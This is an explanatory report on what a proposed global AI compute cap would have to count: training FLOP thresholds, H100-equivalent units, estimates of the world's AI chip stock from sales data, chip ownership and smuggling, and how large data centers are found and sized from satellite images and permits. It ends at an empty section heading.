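# How many AI chips and data centers a global compute cap would have to track

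## What would a global compute cap have to count?

A global compute cap is a proposed international rule that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), a type of arithmetic operation. Under a cap, governments would agree on a training threshold, the number of FLOP above which they would supervise or forbid a run. No such rule is in force, though several groups have drafted one.

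The drafts turn a limit on FLOP into a duty to track chips, because inspectors can see and count chips but cannot see from outside a building the arithmetic that those chips perform.

### Why track chips?

The drafters use FLOP as a stand-in for what a model can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit training by the finished model's abilities. They limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reject tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger because testers find only the dangers they thought to look for. A FLOP limit also applies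 before the model exists.

Chips are the easiest part of AI training to control. Anyone can copy software and data, but an AI chip is a physical object that costs tens of thousands of dollars, draws around 1,000 watts and comes from a supply chain with very few companies. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms supply most of the fast memory the chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. The main exception is China's Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025.

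An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialised for doing many simple calculations in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's data center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A good gaming computer can also train a small model, and Nvidia's H100 chip has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They therefore look at the combined capacity of a set of chips, so the rule doesn't cover a few gaming cards, whose total capacity is too small.

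The same chips that train AI models also run them for users, which is called inference. A monitoring body would have to count all of a company's computing capacity, including chips declared for inference, because the company could switch those chips to training.

### Clusters, sites and the H100-equivalent

A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. A site is one or more nearby buildings, with a common owner or operator, that house AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public database that draws on satellite images and building permits, uses a rule of thumb that the buildings of one site are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them, so one entry may hold several clusters. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) used a tighter unit for an older database, chips on one continuous campus. Adding entries from the two databases would therefore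 mix different units.

Chips also differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip or site can perform per second and divides it by the H100's figure, 1.979 × 10^15. The term "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers in the calculation, and chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice the figure that Epoch AI uses, but that figure is for calculations that use a shortcut called sparsity. Epoch AI halves it because most training does not use sparsity.

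Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). When two buildings were running at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimated the site's peak at 5.04 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 255,000 H100e. The site now has just over a million H100e.

H100e is a useful but somewhat crude unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an "imperfect proxy" because it is based on specifications on paper. It also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model produces long outputs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A register in H100e would have missed much of that growth. The same problem affects training, because current methods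 have a model generate many attempts at a problem and then learn from the graded results.

Older chips pose the opposite problem, because their H100e ratings can overstate how fast they train models. Epoch AI accepts 8-bit speed in either integer or floating-point format, but developers train frontier models in floating-point. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, supports only the integer format, so its rating reflects a speed that developers can seldom use in training. Compared with an H100 training in 8-bit, an A100 delivers about half the speed its rating implies. For newer chips, IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips are much faster than the H100's generation in 4-bit arithmetic, an advantage that an 8-bit unit does not measure.

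MIRI's draft defines the H100-equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, at 990 trillion operations per second. Using 8-bit arithmetic instead would usually give the same ratio between two chips, because most chips run 16-bit arithmetic at about half their 8-bit speed.

### From chips to FLOP

One formula connects the chips in a building to a limit on training:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

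Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice; they lose most of the rest waiting for data and for each other. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100e perform 16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10^16, operations per second. A run of 10^22 FLOP would then take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take two years. Scher and colleagues arrive at the same two figures and describe the assumptions as realistic but optimistic. Both times would double at 25% utilisation, and double again for a developer who had to train in 16-bit.

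Larger clusters take proportionally less time. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known training run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025.

| Cluster size | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 H100e | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
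| 10,000 H100e | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days |

(All times assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic.)

The table shows why a low training threshold requires a low cluster threshold, which is the number of H100e above which an owner must declare a set of chips. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP but required declarations only from 1,000 H100e upward. The monitoring body would not have to track a great many small sites, but the owner of an undeclared cluster just under the line could break the ban in about 12 days. If the ban were set at 10^26 FLOP, the same cluster would need more than three years. Roughly, a training threshold a hundred times higher allows a cluster threshold a hundred times higher for the same margin of safety.

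The obvious way to evade a cluster threshold is to split the cluster. The formula adds up all the chips that work on a run, wherever they are, and 63 separate sets of 16 H100e have the same capacity as one cluster of about 1,000. Slow connections between the sets would reduce their utilisation by an amount that depends on the training method. A cluster threshold therefore works only if someone also checks that small sets are not working together.

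### What the proposals would cover

An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap set a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP and a lower danger threshold at 10^21, above which developers would have to show that they follow safeguards. States would report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft puts no number on "large". The formula gives an idea of what the lower threshold would demand. Sixteen H100e pass 10^21 FLOP in under 18 hours. To stretch that to a week, the line would have to sit below two H100e, which is absurd as a rule for registering clusters. (The draft also counts 32-bit operations, and its parties would have to settle how an 8-bit operation converts.)

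MIRI's draft of November 2025 is much more specific. Scher and colleagues propose three limits on training:

- Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval, with inspectors from the United States and China present at the facility.
- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned.
- For models that already exist when the agreement starts, further training above 10^23 FLOP is banned, since many of those models are public and no one can recall them.

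These thresholds are strict. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. A developer could not lower a run's counted compute by using lower-precision arithmetic, because the draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

On the hardware side, the draft covers any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100e. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together. That bandwidth is faster than ordinary internet connections outside data centers, so the rule applies to deliberate networking but not to home users. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would be a covered cluster. Fewer chips are needed to pass the threshold if they are newer. Seven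 TPUv7s are enough, since each counts as 2.3 H100e.

Each country would have 120 days to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. The register would list their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The country would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their present owners if inspectors can secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities, a step known as consolidation, but their owners could keep using the chips remotely.

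Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100e partly because of how long training would take at that size. An owner of 16 undeclared H100e could reach the monitored level in a week, which they consider tolerable because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. A forbidden run would take two years, which is impractically long. They also wanted a threshold that nobody would exceed by accident. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab.

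The remaining reason favors a higher threshold, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They call 1,000 unclear, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Smaller clusters are less conspicuous partly because they use less electricity. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database have between 0.8 and 1.3 kilowatts of power supply for computing per H100e. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100e needs roughly 80 to 130 megawatts, plus large substations and cooling plant, while 16 H100e need 13 to 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a threshold of 16 is likely to be challenging, but say it might still have to drop to 8.

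The threshold of 16 also depends on the rest of the agreement. They call it "plausibly sufficient" only alongside a ban on research into better training methods, because such methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability and would require lowering the threshold year after year. The ban also covers methods for training across scattered chips, which would make it easier to split a cluster.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' "Compute Pause Button" sets no threshold and would have an expert panel revise the limit regularly. Much of the scheme applies before chips reach a data center: a global chip registry, a record of custody from the factory onward, identity checks on buyers, production quotas, and limits built into the hardware. A body that ran such a registry would count every chip when it was made, so the number of clusters would matter less. The paper cites 10^25 FLOP for a training run and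 10^20 operations per second for a cluster as examples of figures in other proposals. The cluster figure equals about 50,000 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, more than 3,000 times MIRI's threshold.

### Dozens of sites or many thousands

That range, from 16 to 50,000 H100e, matters because the threshold determines how many clusters the monitoring body might have to track. The number of clusters above a threshold cannot exceed the total stock of chips divided by that threshold. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. A stock of 20 million H100e, used here as a round figure for illustration, would allow at most 200 clusters above 100,000 H100e. The maximum rises to 2,000 clusters at a threshold of 10,000 H100e, 20,000 at a threshold of 1,000, and 1.25 million at a threshold of 16.

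The actual numbers are far below these ceilings because a few very large sites hold much of the stock. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.475 million H100e, equivalent to about 92,000 clusters of 16. Epoch AI's database lists 99 sites in all. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A small team of researchers compiled the list mainly from public evidence, and a treaty covering only the very largest facilities could start from one about that long.

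The choice of threshold matters for the rest of the capacity. Epoch AI warns that its methods miss many sites below 100 megawatts, or around 100,000 H100e by the power ratio above. Its older database listed systems built after 2024 if they had at least 1,000 H100s. That database included over 500 clusters but covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity as of March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*. Nobody has a comparable list that includes clusters as small as 16 H100s.

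Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could start with the largest data centers. Countries would declare and centralise every data center above 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, with smaller clusters to follow as intelligence services get better at finding them. The drawback is that a state planning to cheat would have extra weeks to break up a large cluster and hide the pieces. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 test ban treaty as a precedent for fitting a rule to what inspectors can detect. That treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were so hard to detect.

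## How many advanced AI chips exist?

According to Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales data, chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the data as the most complete public picture of the world's stock.

The number of chips and their total capacity in H100e match by coincidence. The data include Google's old TPU v4i, at 0.07 H100e per chip, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 2.5, and the average up to 2025 was close to one. That average is already rising. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, averaging about 2.5 H100e each. Inspectors counting chips will therefore need a different total from analysts measuring capacity.

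The end of 2025 is still the firmest baseline, but the stock was much larger by late 2026. Five makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Nvidia accounted for 2.96 million of that and Google for 976,000. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held, makers shipped about 22 million more H100e in the first nine months of 2026, and the stock passed 40 million.

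A common older figure, 4 million H100e, dates from early 2025 and covers only Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's first total was 15 million H100e, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 8, 2026. That total was lower than 20 million mainly because the data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it sells, but it reports its revenue every quarter. The methodology of Epoch AI works back from that revenue:

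1. Take Nvidia's revenue from computing products for data centers, which excludes networking equipment, and remove 1–5% for software and cloud services.
2. Split the rest between chip models, mostly from what Nvidia's executives told investors.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get a number of chips.
4. Multiply each number by the model's H100e rating.

The quarter from February to April 2025 is a good example because Nvidia gave unusually full details. It sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, which was about 13% of its compute revenue. That implies total compute revenue of about $35 billion, or $34 billion without software and cloud services. Nvidia said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue. The rest came from H100s and H200s, which Epoch AI groups together. The prices below are the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

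| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Number of chips | H100e per chip | Capacity in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (B200) | $23.8 billion | $37,200 | 640,000 | 2.53 | 1.62 million |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $25,600 | 219,000 | 1 | 0.22 million |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 million |
| Total | $34 billion | | 1.26 million | | 1.90 million |

This simplified version comes close to the published numbers. A January 2026 table from Epoch AI lists 1.2 million Nvidia chips, or 1.7 million H100e, for January to March 2025, which shares two months with the example. Nvidia's financial quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes sales were spread evenly over each financial quarter and reassigns them to calendar quarters.

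H20s made up almost a third of the chips in that quarter but only 3% of the capacity. An error in the H20 count would therefore hardly change the total in H100e, but it would greatly change the number of chips on an inspector's list.

Price is the least certain number in the calculation, because large customers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells some chips on their own and others inside complete servers, where the revenue also covers other parts. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200 between $33,000 and $42,000. In the example, that would be 721,000 Blackwell chips at the low price and 567,000 at the high price, a difference of about 390,000 H100e for one type of chip in one quarter.

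### How well the Nvidia estimate holds up

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. His figures provide a check on Epoch AI's calculation, which gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

This is a good result for a method that starts from financial statements, but the Blackwell figure is still about 15% too low. Since each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, the gap is roughly 1.2 million H100e, and the excess of Hoppers offsets only 0.3 million of it. Epoch AI lists several possible causes, such as assuming too high a Blackwell price or assigning revenue to the wrong generation, but doesn't resolve the difference. The revenue figures also differ, since Huang put Hopper sales at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's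 accounts implies about $126 billion.

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI halved the number because each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and Nvidia had started to count each die as a GPU. A treaty would have to settle such questions in its definitions. If one country registered chips and another dies, their totals for the same hardware would differ by a factor of two.

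### The other makers

Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates their number from what Google pays Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Around 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and Google was by far the largest customer, which suggests that it spent about $12 billion. Epoch AI divides this spending by the price per chip, which it estimates by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of making each TPU. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500 at a 60% margin. The estimated price of the current TPUv7 is about $12,000.

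The result depends heavily on which TPUs Google was buying at the time, and neither company says much about that. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions after talking to experts. According to its changelog, the estimated number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimated capacity rose by 36% because the revision assumes a faster switch to stronger chips. Based on the January table, this added about 0.8 million H100e.

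AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in selling chips to other companies, reports its AI chip revenue together with revenue from ordinary server processors. Epoch AI's one firm figure for 2024 is AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI can only estimate that they made up between 25% and 40% of AMD's data center revenue.

The data are weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon uses them in its own data centers and has no outside price or revenue line for them. Epoch AI first estimated the total from the size of two large Amazon sites, seen by satellite, and from guesses about the share of all Trainium2 chips held there. Its estimate was about 2.5 million Trainium2s, and in a note to the January table it said it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch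 AI cut its estimate the next month, lowering the world total by about 0.74 million H100e.

The Trainium figures remain patchy. As of February 2026, Epoch AI had left out the newest model, Trainium3, for lack of evidence. Its estimate for older Amazon chips delivered in 2024 ranged from 200,000 to 1 million. Each of these has less than a third of a Trainium2's capacity, so the uncertainty has little effect on the total in H100e, but it would greatly affect how many chips a register would have to list.

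For Huawei, Epoch AI compares other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 650,000 of Huawei's leading Ascend 910C chips for 2025. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000, and the US Commerce Department expected only 200,000 Huawei AI chips of all kinds. Epoch AI sides mostly with SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow. Bernstein's numbers convert to about 390,000 H100e, below its lower bound, and Epoch AI itself calls its intervals for Huawei's chip numbers "relatively unprincipled".

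Cambricon, a smaller Chinese company, has the clearest record, with 117,436 units sold listed in its 2025 annual report. Epoch AI excludes small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips, equivalent to about 29,000 H100e. If the larger makers also reported unit sales, most of the work described so far would be unnecessary.

### How wide the error is and what the data omit

Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals where it can. The upper bound is usually about twice the lower, but this varies a lot by chip. In the January table, the interval for third-quarter 2025 sales is 298,000 to 404,000 for Nvidia's B200 and 24,000 to 78,000 for the new TPUv7.

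These intervals apply to one type of chip in one quarter. If the whole stock were uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, it could be between 13 million and 30 million H100e. The real range is probably narrower, because most of the capacity is Nvidia's, for which the evidence is best, and because unrelated errors partly cancel. But an error shared across quarters, such as a wrong price for Blackwell, wouldn't cancel, because it would push the estimate for every quarter since late 2024 in the same direction.

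The data omit some chips. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably far weaker than an H100. Little is public about Microsoft's Maia chip. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but probably missed that target. Chips from startups such as Cerebras and Groq are also missing. Epoch AI thinks that all of these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, judging partly by how little analysts hear about them. But 10% would still be around 2 million H100e. The data also exclude gaming cards.

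The records start in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the others, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that have failed or that owners have scrapped. Neither choice changes the H100e total much, because sales have grown so fast that makers shipped over half of the stock in 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* treats wear and retirement as negligible for the same reason. In the January table, all the Nvidia chips sold in 2022 add up to about 270,000 H100e, a little over 1% of the stock at the end of 2025.

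But those same sales came to about 770,000 chips, or nearly 4% of the world's total by number, which is too many for inspectors to ignore. An owner could hide old chips by reporting them as scrapped, so the monitoring body would need some proof that they no longer existed.

### Chips sold and chips running

A chip counts as sold well before it is running, because after delivery the buyer still has to install it in a server, connect the server to others and supply power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

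The 16 million figure is the total sold by the end of September 2025, assuming that installation takes one quarter. If it takes two quarters, the total falls to about 12 million. The evidence for the shorter delay comes largely from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. In May 2025 it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The actual delay could be longer because Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before they reach a company like CoreWeave. Chips can also wait longer if a data center doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

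Even company disclosures can be ambiguous. Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed," which could mean delivered or in use. Epoch AI thinks they were probably in use, because Amazon also said that customers had reserved all of them.

A cap would have to cover idle chips as well as those running in data centers. Idle chips can't train a model, but they could start within months, and a list of working data centers would not include them. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million H100e were in warehouses, server factories and unfinished buildings, or in transit between them. These chips are probably also easier to divert than chips already installed in a large machine. MIRI's draft requires advance notice of chip movements, and at this level of sales those notices would arrive constantly.

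### Who owns the stock

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, and Meta had about 2.3 million.

These shares are less certain than the total because they depend on additional estimates. Nvidia has told investors several times that its largest customers, the big cloud companies, bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, which it checks against each company's capital spending. For 2025 it assigns Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data center sales, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google 9% each. It then counts all TPUs as Google's and all Trainiums as Amazon's. Counting TPUs this way will get harder, since Broadcom planned to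 start selling them directly to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026.

This concentration is very helpful for a monitoring body, because five companies, all of them American, could declare some 14 million H100e from their own records. The other 29%, about 5.8 million H100e, would take far more work to track. Chinese companies held roughly 1.16 million of these, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, and xAI had about 550,000 in its two main data centers in Memphis. Smaller cloud companies, other businesses, governments and universities hold the remaining 4 million or so, mostly in Nvidia chips. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of these owners, and any sizeable cluster that isn't publicly known likely belongs to one of them.

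Ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, based on Epoch AI's calculation from the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed. Anthropic probably used over 1 million. Even together with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the capacity then running.

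The company using a data center's chips can change quickly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e. The hardware kept the same location and owner, but a different company could now train on it. A cap limits training runs, so a register that listed only the owner and address would miss this change. Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of chip use in September 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five leading developers.

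### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can evade existing export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into the country by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

At the median of 660,000 H100e, smuggled chips would be about 3% of the world's stock and a little over a third of China's. The figure above of 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies appears to exclude smuggled chips, so China's share is calculated from a combined total of about 1.8 million.

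The world total probably includes the smuggled chips, although sales records can be wrong about where they are. Nvidia records the revenue when it sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up. It often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so its books may not identify the final user. Epoch AI does not explicitly model smuggling in its ownership data, and most of these chips presumably appear there under buyers outside China.

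Export controls are weaker than a global cap would be, because they apply at the border and the exporting country has little power to search buildings in China. As a party to a treaty, China would have its own duty to find undeclared chips. The estimate is still reason for caution, because the trade took place while the US government was trying to stop it, and the high end of the range is more than five times the low end.

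### Why a cap needs a register

Epoch AI's estimate is good enough for following the growth of AI, which is its purpose, but enforcing a cap would require much more precise data. MIRI's proposed threshold is only 16 H100e. Even a cluster of 1,000 H100e, which could break the proposed training ban in about 12 days, is only 1/20,000 of the stock at the end of 2025. The known gaps and corrections in the data are all far larger than such a cluster.

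| Gap or correction | Size in H100e | Number of 16-H100e sets it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold but perhaps not yet running | 4–8 million | 250,000–500,000 |
| Makers that the data omit | up to about 2 million | 125,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 0.29–1.6 million | 18,000–100,000 |
| Blackwell chips, Nvidia's figure against Epoch AI's | 1.2 million | 75,000 |
| Revision of TPU capacity, January 2026 | 0.8 million | 50,000 |
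| Revision of Trainium2 numbers, March 2026 | 0.74 million | 46,000 |

An estimate accurate to 1% would be very hard to produce, and it could still be off by 200,000 H100e, enough for 200 clusters of 1,000 H100e each. Even a perfect total would not help inspectors find a missing cluster, because a total calculated by dividing revenue by price can't be used to locate individual chips.

With an inventory of individual chips, like the register in MIRI's draft, inspectors can compare the chips that left the factory with the chips they find. If one is missing, they can identify which one and question its last known holder.

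New chips would be fairly easy to register at the few factories that make them, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Chips already in use would be harder to track, because no global register recorded the first 20 million when they were made, and some have since passed through several distributors. Owners would have to declare their chips, and the monitoring body would have to trace undeclared ones from old sales records.

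The revenue-based estimate would still be a useful outside check on those declarations. If governments declared 15 million H100e for the end of 2025, against estimated sales of about 20 million, uncertainty about prices alone could not explain the gap, and inspectors would have good reason to ask the chipmakers for their shipping records. If they declared 19.9 million, the estimate would be too imprecise to show whether the missing 100,000 H100e were an estimation error or were in a hundred hidden clusters.

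## How many large AI data centers are there?

On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI's public database of AI data centers listed 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the power available to servers and network equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Three days earlier, the database covered 96 sites and 15.1 GW. Half of the added power came from a higher estimate for one site, Colossus 2, which rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts (MW).

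A monitoring body would need a narrower count of only the sites running above its cluster threshold, because some of the 99 have no chips yet and the rest vary enormously in size. Epoch AI published a site-by-site table on June 11, 2026 that listed 56 sites. Of these, 17 were still empty and the other 39 each had more than 10,000 H100e. Twenty-five of those had more than 100,000, but none had reached a million.

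The November count combines that table with two later records. Globaia (2026), which charts the same data, published a copy dated September 4, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists changes up to November 6.

| Capacity running at the site | Sites on June 11, 2026 | Sites in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million H100e | 0 | 2 |
| Over 100,000 H100e | 25 | at least 34 |
| Over 10,000 H100e | 39 | at least 59 |

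(Each row includes the sites in the rows above it.)

The two sites above a million are Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. The other November figures are minimums, assuming Epoch AI has not since revised any other site below the threshold. They exclude sites due to open after June unless a later record lists them as running.

Including planned capacity would give much larger numbers. The 86 sites then in Globaia's copy of the database had 13.9 million H100e running and would have 64 million when finished. One of them, Stargate's second Texas site, had no power online in July, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that it will have 3.6 million H100e, more than twice the current capacity of Colossus 2.

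Such projections often change. In June, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November. At the end of November, the site still wasn't among the five largest, the smallest of which had 769,000. Epoch AI had also cut the site's projected final size in October, from 3.7 million to 2.25 million. A monitoring body would want a list of construction sites to plan ahead, but it should keep that list separate from its list of operating data centers, because a building without chips can't train AI models.

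### Finding and measuring a site

Most searches begin with a news story, a company statement or a permit. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a *New York Times* report first led its researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. In satellite images of Madison County, they found a large area of freshly cleared land and identified the buildings there as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

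From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, so the researchers check for equipment that a warehouse doesn't need. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside, around the building or on its roof, where their fans are visible. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Because the generators pollute the air, the owner normally needs an air quality permit, which lists their number and capacity and sometimes includes blueprints of the whole site.

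The cooling equipment gives the first estimate of size. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. Satellite images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

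It is harder to tell whether the equipment is in use. The researchers look for steam, cars parked in front of the entrance, and the colored smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images. At Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, snow lay in some fan openings in December 2025. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off. These signs can conflict with what companies announce. The records that Globaia copied list a building at Lake Mariner in New York State as operational from March 31, 2026, based on the owner's statements, but a drone video from May 8 showed no fans moving.

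### From power to chips at Abilene

The next step is to convert IT power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other IT equipment)

The Stargate site in Abilene has eight buildings. The developer, Crusoe, reported 103 MW of IT power for each, and Epoch AI's chip counts come to about 50,400 Nvidia Blackwell chips per building. That is about 2,040 watts per chip. Roughly 1,170 watts go to the chip itself, and the rest powers its share of the processors, memory, networking and other equipment. Each chip counts as about 2.53 H100e, so one building has about 127,000 H100e and all eight have 1.02 million.

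Abilene is one of the best-documented sites in the world. Epoch AI had six separate estimates of its total power, based on substations, chillers, gas turbines, chip numbers and company reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, including cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The opening dates are less certain than the power figures. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first building to September 26, 2025, because Crusoe announced a few days later that the first phase was live and a satellite image showed a finished building with neatly parked cars. The second date comes from a Texas building filing. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, but in April Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that only 200 MW were operational. Epoch AI then pushed back its dates for the rest of the site, according to its *Changelog*.

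On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. The database showed only four until October 28, so for almost seven weeks it was missing about 255,000 H100e at a site that its researchers were watching closely. Epoch AI assumed that Buildings 7 and 8 would be running by November 1, but no announcement supports that date. It based the estimate on Building 8, which in March looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before Building 3 opened. If the last two buildings were late, Abilene had only 764,000 H100e in November, and Colossus 2 was the only site known to have more than a million.

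### How large the errors are

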